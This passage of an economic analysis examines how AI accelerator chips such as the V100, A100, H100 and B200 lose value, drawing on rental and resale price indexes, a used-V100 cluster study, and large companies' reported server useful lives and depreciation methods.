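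Better software also extends a chip's life. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites an estimate by analysts at Alpine Macro that software has made the A100 two to three times faster than it was at launch. An A100 can therefore earn more, but software also makes new chips faster. In a full building, the A100 is worth keeping only if its gains keep up with theirs.

In October 2026, customers were still paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, despite the arrival of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joked at the company's developer conference in March 2025 that once Blackwell shipped in volume, nobody would take Hopper chips, the H100's generation, even for free. When it did, H100 rents fell for some months and then recovered. Blackwell chips did more work per watt, but too few were available to do all the work customers wanted.

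In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he didn't want the company to get stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation of chips. That concern is consistent with the strong market for H100s. On the December figures, an owner who had filled every available megawatt with H100s was earning $1.84 per kilowatt at the $2.74 rent, while B200s would have earned $3.45 even after covering their purchase cost. Buying in stages leaves an owner some capacity for each new generation.

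### A year on discarded chips

In 2024, Cao and colleagues built a working cluster from 128 used V100s and second-hand processors, memory and circuit boards for about $32,000. By March 2026, the same parts would have cost $22,000. The team ran the cluster for a year and replaced only one GPU.

Engineers usually run a large model by splitting each layer across several chips, which then have to combine their results at every layer. The links between V100s are too slow to do this well. The researchers instead gave each chip one or more whole layers, so it only had to pass its output to the next chip. This needed about 3 gigabytes a second, roughly 1% of what the links could carry. The servers' CPUs moved the data while the GPUs kept calculating.

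With this arrangement, the 128 V100s ran Llama 70B at 1,512 tokens per second on a test with long prompts and short answers, while eight H100s ran it at 19,885. The gap was smaller on short prompts with long answers, where the V100s ran at 2,536 tokens per second and the H100s at 10,372. Each H100 therefore matched the throughput of 65 to 210 V100s, depending on the test.

At US electricity prices, the researchers estimated that the V100s cost $0.20 per million tokens to run in the long-prompt test, against about $0.01 for the H100s. The inference company Together AI charged $0.88 per million tokens for a model of this size, so they conclude that V100s can still be very profitable. They also estimated that the V100s' carbon emissions per token were about 41 times those of B200s.

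That conclusion looks too generous. An electricity cost of $0.20 per million tokens implies that each V100 drew only about 60 watts, although Nvidia rates the card at up to 300. The figures also imply 60 watts for a much smaller model that kept the cards far busier and should have drawn more power, so the electricity estimate is probably too low. If the cards drew 240 watts, electricity alone would cost about $0.80 per million tokens and take nearly all the income.

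The running cost also excludes space. At Together AI's price, the cluster would earn between $4.80 and $8.00 an hour at full load, or four to six cents per V100. Colocation for a single A100 costs $0.36 an hour. On this job, the V100s therefore pass the cash-cost test only where the owner has a nearly free building and very cheap power.

An easier job can reverse the result. Running an eight-billion-parameter model with long prompts, the cluster handled about 224,000 tokens per second, more than three times as many as a single B200. At Together AI's price of $0.10 per million tokens for small models, that would bring in about $0.63 an hour per V100. If the same model generated long answers, the income would fall to about $0.02 an hour per V100.

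## Reading rental and resale prices

An owner with no profitable work for old chips can still sell them or rent them out, and the prices show how quickly chips lose value. Resale prices measure economic depreciation directly, but few used AI chips are sold publicly. Rents are easier to observe, and they affect resale prices because a chip is worth the discounted sum of its future net rents.

How much a rise in rents raises resale prices depends on how long buyers expect it to last. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. After subtracting cash costs of about $0.40 an hour, the owner's net rent rose 50%, from $1.30 to $1.95. Buyers of used H100s should have paid 50% more per chip if they expected the higher rent to last for the rest of the chip's life, but only about $5,700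 more if they expected it to last a single year.

### Five prices for the same chip

In September 2026, Microsoft's Azure cloud advertised the H100 at a list price of $12.29 an hour and sold spare hours on the same chip at a spot price of about $2.30, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026). Large customers seldom pay the full list price. The spot price is lower because Azure can take the chip back when someone else needs it. Traders also use "spot" for any rental that starts at once, and that is the word's meaning in the price indexes.

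On-demand customers pay by the hour without a commitment, usually at the list price. According to SemiAnalysis, providers rarely change these rates. They let the number of idle chips vary and reset the price only when too many or too few are idle. Amazon, for example, cut its on-demand H100 rate by about 44% in June 2025. In a shortage, the rate can stay flat even when no chips are left to rent, so the share of chips in use is a better guide to demand than the price.

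Most of the rental market uses privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year price the most sensitive to a shortage, because smaller AI companies compete for one-year contracts with large buyers who need more compute than their long-term contracts supply.

| Price | What the customer gets | Example for an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| List | The advertised rate, before any discount | $12.29 an hour (Azure, September 2026) |
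| On-demand | Hours without a commitment | $3.99 an hour (Lambda, September 2026) |
| Spot | Spare hours that the provider can take back | About $2.30 an hour (Azure, September 2026) |
| One-year contract | A guaranteed chip for a year | $2.35 an hour (March 2026) |
| Resale | The chip itself | $18,500 (GPU only, March 2026) |

The resale figure comes from Cao and colleagues and is for a second-hand H100. Many chips are never resold. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *The Second Contract* that owners rarely move an installed rack, and that some loan agreements forbid its sale. The rack's value becomes clear when the first rental contract ends and the owner and customer agree a new price. The owner will accept any price that is better than leaving a powered rack idle, and the customer will pay up to what it would cost to produce the hours itself.

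IntuitionLabs cites an analysis in which CoreWeave's H100 contracts renewed at 95% of their original price, which would mean very little depreciation. But Cape Fear Advisors recommends checking how much two companies depend on each other before trusting their renewal price, and Microsoft supplied 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Renewal figures also leave out customers who let their contracts lapse.

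### Why the indexes disagree

Ornn's B200 rent rose 40%, from $6.38 to $8.92, in the three months to early December 2026. SemiAnalysis' index rose only 20%, from $5.52 to $6.62, according to Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026).

Ornn and its partner describe Ornn's index as the first to use only completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). That excludes advertised rates that nobody pays. But the index tracks spot prices, and people who need a chip immediately pay extra during a shortage, so it can rise well above what most customers pay under contract.

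SemiAnalysis averages prices from many more places. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly calculation that takes one price from each provider and gives the most weight to hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners. The calculation rejects implausible jumps and reuses a provider's last price for a limited time if the current one is missing. For the H100, it also blends in a survey of contract prices. These rules stop one odd quote from moving the index, but they can also hide a real change. The H100 composite was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, while one-year contract prices rose by 38%.

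SemiAnalysis measured that rise with a separate index of one-year contracts. Every month it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, takes the middle half of the prices they report, and checks them against actual deals. SemiAnalysis arranges some of those deals itself and helps AI labs find chips, so it may hear disproportionately from customers who are struggling to get them.

Silicon Data publishes separate prices for spot rentals, 12-month contracts and 24-month contracts. It also reports separately on neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. Its B200 price was between $5.50 and $5.80 in August 2026, according to 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026). That is close to SemiAnalysis's figure for early September and well below Ornn's.

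The two H100 prices from mid-October, $2.74 for completed rentals and $3.53 for advertised rates, differ for similar reasons. EconoTimes notes that the first gives more weight to larger rentals, and large customers usually get discounts. The second is the median of 36 listings from 34 providers. In July 2026 CF Benchmarks published rules for another H100 index, saying that no transparent reference price was widely established. Until one is, analysts who take the starting price from one index and the final price from another can get very different trends depending on which indexes they choose.

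### The H100's fall and recovery

In the summer of 2023, when H100s were hardest to find, some customers paid more than $8 an hour to rent one. Prices then collapsed, and Cheah, in *$2 H100s*, called the collapse the bursting of a rental bubble. SemiAnalysis' figures show that customers who could commit for a year had never paid close to $8. The contract prices below are the midpoints of SemiAnalysis' published ranges.

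| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.98 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.00 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.35 |

Rents fell because providers had many idle chips and wanted to rent them out before the next generation arrived. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, attributes the 2025 decline mainly to smaller providers, since hyperscalers mostly kept their rates unchanged. Amazon's June cut was an exception.

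H100 contract prices stopped falling in October 2025, although most observers had expected Nvidia's Blackwell chips to push rents lower still. By February 2026, on-demand H100s had sold out, and in April the one-year rental price reached about $2.40. Later figures come from other indexes. Ornn's index stood at $3.28 in September, and an index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 on 16 October, up 4.6% from a month earlier.

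To compare periods of different lengths, an analyst can convert each change into an annual rate:

g = (final price ÷ starting price)^(1/years) − 1

For one-year H100 contracts, the result depends almost entirely on the dates:

| Window | Change in price | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 to October 2025 | $2.98 to $1.70 | −24% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 | +117% |
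| Second quarter of 2024 to March 2026 | $2.35 to $2.35 | 0% |
| Second half of 2023 to March 2026 | $2.98 to $2.35 | −9% |

Both rates are calculated correctly, so a critic of AI spending could quote the first and a chip lender the second. The 117% is the least useful because it is a five-month surge extrapolated to a full year. If the surge had continued, a contract would have cost about $3.70 by October.

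The 9% annual decline is the best guide for someone who plans to hold chips for years. It covers a period that begins in one shortage and ends in another, so much of their effect on prices cancels out. If the 2026 shortage was the worse of the two, the figure may still understate how fast chips lose value. For the group with 10,000 chips, a 9% annual decline would leave about 60% of the original rent after five years, and a 24% decline would leave about 25%.

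### The A100, H200 and B200

The A100 has a longer record. IntuitionLabs gives its price as about $12,500 at launch in 2020 and $10,000 by 2023. Zeoli estimates that its rent fell by 18% a year. At that rate, recent rents of $1.02 to $1.58 an hour would imply a starting rent of roughly $3.60 to $5.50.

Even the A100 became more expensive to rent in 2026. In an interview for theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Silicon Data's founder said that prices for every chip fell in 2025, but that on-demand rates at neoclouds had risen 15% to 20% since January 2026 for the A100, H100 and B200. That increase reversed about one year of the A100's usual price decline.

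The venture investor Tunguz reports that new supply had cut the B200's premium over the H200, an H100 with more memory, to $0.28 an hour by November 2025. The premium was back to $1.80 by the spring of 2026. On Ornn's index, the B200's rent reached a record $6.11 on 30 May and slipped, but by December it was 46% above that peak. After the slip, traders on the prediction market Kalshi had doubted that the rent would pass the May peak again, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026).

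Tunguz interprets the widening premium as a sign that older chips are depreciating. They are losing value relative to the B200, but the H200 was still in demand. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. By September, the provider RunPod charged $3.29 an hour for an H100, $4.59 for an H200 and $6.79 for a B200.

### Resale prices that seem to conflict

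In October 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company's chips carry "the lowest" risk of any asset, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk*. The report that used B200s were selling for 158% of their original price seems to support him, but the March 2026 listings, with V100s down 99.4% and 40-gigabyte A100s down 84.2%, seem to show the opposite.

The 158% comes from a chart that Silicon Data posted on X in September, and the October report in HardverFokusz repeated it. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (MPAK, 2026) describes the rest of the chart. The H100 had lost a little under half its price after four years, and the A100 had fallen to 25% of its original price. The third chip, which gained value, is newer than both.

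News sites have sometimes copied Silicon Data's numbers carelessly. In an item labeled as AI-written, 金融界 reported that B200 rents rose "50% to 80%" between January and August, from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Those prices amount to a rise of 10% to 20%. The AI may have mistaken a rise in cents for a percentage.

The meaning of "original price" is also unclear, because Nvidia publishes no list price for these chips. IntuitionLabs reports that buyers were paying $45,000 to $50,000 for new B200s in 2026. If the original price was about $30,000, a used B200 cost about as much as a new one. The owner made a real profit, but it came from a rise in the price of both new and used B200s, which could reverse.

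Used H100s remained cheaper than new ones through the boom. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a new price index lists a server with eight H100s at $324,438 new and $246,000 refurbished, or 24% less.

Age explains much of the gap between the V100 and the B200. The V100 was almost eight years old in March 2026 and had lost its software support, while the B200 had been shipping for about a year when Silicon Data posted its chart. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to used prices:

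P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age in months, and τ sets the time scale. When β is above 1, the chip loses a larger percentage of its current price each month as it ages. The researchers found β to be 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100, which would mean that a chip keeps most of its price for several years and then loses it quickly.

The curve is weak evidence about the first years because the data begin three to four years after launch. It is also a poor forecast. It implies that by September 2026 a 40-gigabyte A100 would sell for about 7% of its launch price, while Silicon Data put the A100 at 25%. Silicon Data may have been tracking the 80-gigabyte version, but the gap is large.

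A chip's price also depends on the form in which it is sold and on its memory. The $60 V100 is a bare module that needs a special circuit board. With the other parts of Cao and colleagues' cluster included, the cost came to $172 per GPU. An H100 cost $18,500 by itself and $30,750 as part of a refurbished server. The team's performance tests list a used A100, apparently the 80-gigabyte version, at $5,800, three times the price of the 40-gigabyte card.

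The price can depend as much on the seller and the country as on the chip. According to Hashrate Index, hyperscalers supply most used chips, either directly or through firms that dispose of old computer equipment. Cao and colleagues paid $215 per V100 for a bulk order in May 2024, although their fitted price curve implies about $710 for that date. The curve may therefore combine single-card listings from earlier years with a bulk price from 2026, which would exaggerate the recent fall.

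In China, export controls and smuggling crackdowns have pushed prices far above American ones. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that used A100 servers tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found servers with a newer Blackwell chip on sale for five to six times the US price. US owners cannot legally collect most of that premium.

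The broadest evidence comes from Barkr, whose monthly index compares each GPU model's resale price with that model's own past prices, so sales of newer, more expensive models can't push it up. The index started at 100 in July 2024 and reached a record 118.2 in March 2026, the same month as the weak V100 and A100 listings. One-year H100 rents were almost the same in both months. Barkr has found no sign in its data that resale prices follow rents, so a rental index alone would not have shown this rise.

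### What pushed rents up in 2026

SemiAnalysis mainly credits demand, especially from AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks and use far more computing than a chat. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about three months later, helped by its coding agent. Demand also came from image and video generation and from AI companies that had just raised money.

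Memory became scarce at the same time. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen. Some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned purchases in response, which kept new supply off the rental market.

These causes both took hold in January and February, so we can't separate their effects by timing. But if withheld supply had been the main cause, customers would have had to ration their use of AI. Their use surged instead, so demand must have caused much of the price increase.

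Higher prices for new systems support the rent of old chips, since a customer who can't afford a new server will pay more for a used one. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, reports an estimate for an upcoming Nvidia system that includes $1.5 million for its fastest memory, or 7% of the price. Expensive memory therefore can't account for most of the rack's cost, although a memory shortage can still limit how many Nvidia builds.

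Rental and resale prices diverge when powered space is scarce. An H100 that is already running earns a high rent, but an uninstalled one sells cheaply because its buyer has nowhere to plug it in. When chips are scarce, both prices rise. Barkr's record suggests that chips were scarce in March 2026, but a used H100 then cost only about 13 months of net rent, which suggests that powered space was scarce too.

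Evidence from later in the year is harder to reconcile with the demand explanation. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose while cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic sent token prices plunging. Customers used many more tokens but slowed their spending sharply. The lead economist at Ramp, a business payments company, found that the heaviest AI users were slowing the most.

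Rents can rise while token prices fall if each chip produces more tokens. A chip's hourly income is its output multiplied by the price per token, so if the price halves, output must double to keep income the same. Better software and models provided some of that increase. When output rises too little to offset the lower price, the renter pays the difference out of profit or investors' money, and that part of demand lasts only as long as the funding. Ramp's figures include spending by business customers but not AI labs' spending on their own research, so they may understate demand for chips.

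### Shortage premium and durability

A durable chip keeps earning a decent rent even when customers have alternatives. H100 prices from October 2025 are a rough measure of this, because chips were easier to get then and Blackwell was already on sale. About three years after its launch, the H100 still rented for $1.70 on a one-year contract, over four times its cash cost. By March 2026 customers were paying $0.65 more, and this increase, about 28% of the new price, can count as a shortage premium.

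The premium had probably grown by the autumn. If the underlying rent had kept falling at 24% a year, it would have been about $1.28 in October 2026, and more than half of the $2.74 for completed rentals would have been premium. This split is approximate because it compares two different indexes and because Blackwell's slow arrival may already have been supporting the $1.70.

Prices for contracts of different lengths show how long customers expected the shortage to last. Between May and November 2026, Silicon Data's B200 prices rose by 28% for spot rentals, 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. If the 12-month and 24-month contracts cost about the same per hour in May, the 24-month price implies a rise of only about 6% for the second year, which suggests that customers expected the shortage to ease after the first year.

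Buyers of used H100s seem to have been just as cautious. An H100 rented out on a one-year contract at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour brought in about $17,100 after cash costs. If that income had been certain to last five years, a buyer who wanted a 10% return could have paid about $65,000 for the chip. Even as part of a refurbished server, an H100 cost less than half that. The lack of powered data center space explains some of the difference, but buyers evidently did not count on earning $2.35 an hour for five years.

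A fall in demand could bring rents down quickly, because the number of installed chips hardly changes from month to month and owners will accept any rent above their cash cost. SemiAnalysis considers demand "relatively inelastic (for now)", meaning that customers barely cut their use when prices rise. The same insensitivity would make a slump steeper, because lower prices would attract little extra use. If a 10% price cut attracts only 3% more use, rents must fall by about 30% to offset a 10% loss of demand.

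Hoarding could make the drop larger. During the shortage, AI labs renewed their H100 contracts to keep the chips, and neoclouds bought early to avoid further price rises. Once rents start to fall, both have a reason to release spare capacity at the same time.

By the end of 2026, some renters had begun giving up capacity. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that brokers described AI startups quietly looking for others to take over servers they had rented, and according to Parekh, Anthropic was handing chips back. New US limits on serving Chinese customers were also freeing capacity. Ornn's head of markets saw only a single small dip in on-demand rents when the limits took effect, and Silicon Data's head of research saw no effect on demand. The head of one neocloud told TechCrunch that about a gigawatt of computing might return to the market,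 which he thought was too little to cause a glut. All three work in the trade, but the indexes had held up, which is consistent with their accounts.

Older chips have the most to lose from a slump, because cash costs take a larger share of their rent. Suppose all rents halved from their late-2026 levels:

| Dollars per hour | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1.30 | 2.74 | 8.92 |
| Net rent | 0.90 | 2.34 | 8.36 |
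| Net rent after rents halve | 0.25 | 0.97 | 3.90 |
| Loss of net rent | 72% | 59% | 53% |

These are the losses if every chip stays rented. In a glut, some chips would sit idle and customers could move to newer ones as those became cheaper, so the A100 would probably do worse than the table shows. The B200's owner would lose a smaller share of net rent but far more money, especially if they bought at 158% of the original price.

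## Checking the useful lives that companies report

The companies that own the most AI chips have to publish an estimate of how long their equipment will stay useful. This estimate could help the group with 10,000 chips, because these companies observe the performance of far more chips than any outsider does. But a longer estimate also raises reported profit, which gives managers a reason to choose one.

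### How to read a depreciation schedule

The group's accountant charged an equal part of the cost each year. This is straight-line depreciation, and most large owners use it:

yearly charge = (purchase cost − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

The group would record depreciation of $50 million a year on its $300 million of chips over a six-year life, or $100 million a year over a three-year life, assuming no resale value at the end. It pays the full $300 million on the first day in both cases. With the shorter life, it reports $50 million less profit in each of the first three years and $50 million more in each of the next three.

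Parker's *The Useful Life Question* explains that US accounting rules treat the useful life as an estimate. A company that revises it does not restate past results. It spreads the remaining book value over the new remaining life and discloses the effect on that year's profit. Suppose the group began with a five-year life and extended it to six after two years. Each $30,000 chip would then have a book value of $18,000, and its yearly depreciation charge would fall by 25%, from $6,000 to $4,500. For a new chip, the same extension would lower the charge by only 17%.

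It also matters which assets a schedule covers. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) notes that no large owner reports GPUs on a separate line, so the published life covers AI chips together with ordinary servers and network equipment. The longer useful life that Microsoft announced in July 2026, 25 years instead of 15, applies to its data centre buildings, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected only "a minimal benefit" to operating income, CFO Dive reports. The change had a bigger effect on forecast capital spending for 2026, which fell from $190 billion to $175 billion even though Microsoft was not spending any less, because some future leases would no longer count towards it.

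Companies don't depreciate equipment until it is running. According to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), the largest data-centre owners had more than $100 billion of unfinished projects at the end of 2025, on which depreciation had not begun. Quarterly figures in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* show that Meta spent about $72 billion on property and equipment in 2025 and charged $18 billion in depreciation. Most of the 2025 spending will therefore reduce profit in later years, whatever useful life Meta uses.

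### From three years to six

At the start of 2020, large technology companies depreciated their servers over three or four years. Castillo's *Accounting policy changes boost tech earnings* and the AI hardware reference page *GPU Useful Life* record the first extensions of these useful lives. Parker and Sean continue the history through the latest annual reports. The table shows each change and its effect on pre-tax profit in the first year, or the company's forecast of that effect.

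| Company | Changes in server life | Life in latest annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 to 4 years in 2020 (+$2.3 billion); 4 to 5 in 2022 (+$3.6 billion); 5 to 6 in 2024 (+$3.2 billion); 6 to 5 for some servers in 2025 (−$1.4 billion) | 5 or 6 years |
| Microsoft | 3 to 4 years in 2020 (+$2.7 billion); 4 to 6 in 2022 (+$3.7 billion) | 2 to 6 years |
| Alphabet | 3 to 4 years in 2021 (+$2.6 billion); 4 to 6 in 2023 (+$3.9 billion) | Generally 6 years |
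| Meta | 4 to 5 years in two steps in 2022 (+$1.5 billion); 5 to 5.5 in 2025 (+$2.9 billion) | 5 to 5.5 years |
| Oracle | 4 to 5 years in 2022 (+$0.13 billion in one quarter); 5 to 6 in 2024 | 6 years |
| CoreWeave | 5 to 6 years in 2023 (+$0.02 billion) | 6 years |

Oracle's latest change is the least certain, because Parker relies on press summaries for the six-year figure. Behind the Balance Sheet reports that Oracle reassessed the useful lives of its servers in the quarter that began in June 2024. Microsoft's wide range of useful lives has not changed since its 2024 financial year, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*.

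Amazon attributed its 2022 extension to "continuous improvements in our hardware, software, and data center designs", according to the filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Castillo suspected that hardware progress had slowed, so companies felt less pressure to upgrade. Neither reason had much to do with AI chips. Microsoft and Alphabet adopted six-year useful lives in 2022 and early 2023, before they had bought most of the AI chips they now own, so they based the figure largely on experience with other machines.

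Amazon was the first to return to a shorter useful life, cutting it from six years to five for some servers and networking equipment from January 2025. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. It had forecast that the shorter life would reduce its 2025 operating income by $0.7 billion, but the extra depreciation was twice that. The quarterly effect rose from $217 million at the start of the year to about $500 million at the end, probably because Amazon kept buying the kind of equipment the shorter life applied to.

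On the same day, Meta extended the life of most of its servers from five years to 5.5. Parker considers this split the most revealing fact in the debate, because two companies with similar hardware and the same public evidence moved in opposite directions. But Amazon had started from six years, so the changes brought the two companies' estimates closer together. Afterwards, Amazon's affected servers had a shorter life than Meta's, and the rest had a longer one. The companies also use their servers differently, and the rules require each to estimate how long it expects to use its own equipment.

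Behind the Balance Sheet found the sizes of the two effects puzzling. Meta gained $2.9 billion from adding six months to useful lives, while Amazon, a much larger owner, lost less than half as much from removing a whole year. The age of the equipment explains part of this. Adding half a year lowers the annual depreciation charge by 9% on a new server, but by a third on one with a year left. Amazon's cut also covered only a small part of its fleet, and it still used six years for most of its servers. If the affected machines had between four and six years left, they accounted for roughly a fifth to a third of the depreciation at its cloud business.

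### The $176 billion dispute

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle of understating their depreciation. He estimated that the understatement would total about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle's reported earnings would be 26.9% too high and Meta's 20.8% too high. His estimate assumes that AI hardware has an economic life of two to three years, which is how often he expects companies to replace it.

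Given that assumption, the total looks low. Zeoli reports that the four largest buyers planned about $670 billion of capital spending for 2026. If half goes to computing hardware, annual depreciation on it would be $56 billion with a six-year life and $112 billion with a three-year life. For that one year's purchases, the difference would total $168 billion over 2026 to 2028. Lower charges on older equipment, which a three-year schedule would already have written off, would offset some of this, but purchases in 2025, 2027 and 2028 would add to it.

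A short replacement cycle doesn't show that old chips have lost their value, because a company can buy new chips every two years and keep the old ones working. Parker won't endorse the dollar figures without a model that matches each year's hardware to each company's depreciation schedule. A company's estimate of useful life can be too long without being fraudulent. National Law Review explains that extending a useful life is a change of estimate, which accounting rules allow when new information supports it.

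Another critic, Jarc, went further than Burry in Fortune (2025), putting the chips' true economic life at one or two years because Nvidia had begun releasing new chips annually. Jarc dismissed the continuing demand for H100s as the result of AI companies using investors' money to sell computing below cost. According to Kshirsagar, Barclays was cutting its earnings forecasts for AI companies by up to 10% to account for faster depreciation.

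Brightman, the analyst who favours a three-year useful life, uses a stricter test than most. As Fortune describes it, hardware is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its cost of capital and the yearly share of its purchase price. A chip bought at twice the normal price could therefore be obsolete on its first day, even if many customers wanted to rent it. The test is useful for judging whether a purchase was a good investment, but not for predicting how long the owner will keep the chip running, because the purchase price is already spent.

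Nvidia replied that its customers use lives of four to six years because they have observed how long the chips last and how heavily they use them. Nvidia wants buyers to believe this, but most of the fleet records support its claim about how long the chips last. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. A year earlier, he had worried about being stuck with years of depreciation on one generation of chips. Both can be true, since an old chip may be profitable to run and still be a worse use of scarce power than a new one.

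### Whether long lives favour incumbents

Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, raised a different objection in October 2025, arguing that long useful lives work as a subsidy for the largest companies and their partners. His example is Microsoft, which spends about $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure. If half of that buys hardware that lasts three years, the true cost is about $13 billion a year, but spreading the cost over six years reduces the reported expense to $6.5 billion a year. He argues that the difference lets Microsoft support its partner OpenAI, which can then charge less for access to its models.

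Low prices matter most while customers are choosing a supplier. Businesses that build their software around one company's models sign long contracts, train their staff and pass security reviews, which makes leaving expensive. By the time the accounts reflect the chips' loss of value, after three to six years, newcomers might have better technology and still fail to win those customers. Kshirsagar cites Google's dominance of internet search, which lasted even though users could switch with a click.

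The timing he describes is right. If Microsoft spent $40 billion on hardware every year, the gap between the two schedules would be $6.7 billion in the first year and $20 billion in the third. It would then shrink to zero by the sixth year, when annual depreciation would reach $40 billion under both and stay there. The gap lasts longer if spending keeps growing.

The claim that higher reported profits lead to lower prices is weaker. Microsoft pays the $40 billion at once under either schedule, so a longer life gives it no extra cash to pass on to OpenAI. A longer life could help indirectly, if higher reported profits made investors more willing to fund Microsoft or led its managers to set prices too low. Rivals can also choose long lives. CoreWeave, a relative newcomer, uses six years, although *GPU Useful Life* lists Lambda at five and Nebius at four. The case for a three-year life also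 relies partly on the anonymous remark about chip failures, which fleet records contradict.

Kshirsagar leaves open whether the advantage would last. If customers can switch models easily, he expects wasted investment but no permanent harm to competition. He recommends common technical standards to make switching easier, and wants AI projects that receive government support to disclose realistic useful lives for their hardware and the cost of replacing it.

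### An H100 bought in 2023

Zeoli accepts a useful life of six years but objects to spreading the cost evenly over it. His example is an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. Customers rent it 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year, and it costs $0.40 an hour to run. At spot rents in those years, it earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. For the remaining three years, Zeoli assumes a rent of $2.35 an hour, which leaves about $12,000 a year after running costs.

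The owner recovered the purchase price in about 17 months, and half of the six-year income arrived in the first two years. Straight-line depreciation ignores this pattern. An alternative, called sum-of-years-digits, charges more at the start:

charge in year k = cost × (n − k + 1) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

Here n is the useful life. With a six-year life, the divisor is 21, so the owner charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the last.

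| Year | Net rent | Straight-line charge | Profit | Front-loaded charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 | $25,833 | $11,429 | $21,071 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 | $11,133 | $9,524 | $8,276 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 | $8,033 | $7,619 | $7,081 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,333 | $5,714 | $6,286 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,333 | $3,810 | $8,190 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,333 | $1,905 | $10,095 |
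| Total | $101,000 | $40,000 | $61,000 | $40,000 | $61,000 |

Under the straight-line method, profit drops by four-fifths between the first year and the fourth, although the chip does the same work throughout. Zeoli says that the front-loaded charges track the cash within a few points every year. They fit the first year, when 32% of the income arrived, better than the straight-line charges do. But they are too high in the second and third years and too low at the end, so the chip seems to become more profitable as it ages. A schedule that matched this income would have a large charge in the first year and nearly equal charges afterwards.

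US rules would permit companies to front-load depreciation charges, since they allow any systematic and rational method, but Zeoli knows of no company in the industry that does. Car-rental companies, by contrast, base depreciation on used-car prices and revise it every quarter. Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023 when electric cars lost resale value.

CoreWeave's lenders agreed to six-year straight-line depreciation with no resale value at the end, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Their agreement is weak evidence for a six-year useful life, because they took the contracted revenue as their security. Zeoli notes that loans backed by GPUs typically fall due within three to five years, while the customer's contract is still running, so the lenders will mostly have their money back before anyone learns what a six-year-old chip is worth.

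Even on a three-year schedule, this H100 would not have made a loss. The owner would have charged $13,333 a year in depreciation and reported a profit of about $1,400 in the third year and $12,000 a year after that, with no depreciation left to charge.

### How growth flatters margins

The choice of method hardly matters for a company that buys the same number of chips every year, because low profits from its old chips balance high profits from its new ones. A fast-growing company owns mostly new chips, so its results mainly reflect those chips' profitable early years.

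Zeoli models a fleet in which every chip earns what the 2023 H100 did. If purchases grow by 50% a year, 61% of the chips are in their first two years of service, compared with 33% in a fleet that isn't growing. Straight-line depreciation then equals 31% of the fleet's net rent, or 29% if purchases grow by 75% a year, compared with 40% without growth. Growth therefore makes the company's margin look about ten percentage points higher, and this gain disappears when growth stops. With front-loaded charges, depreciation equals 40% to 41% of net rent at every growth rate.

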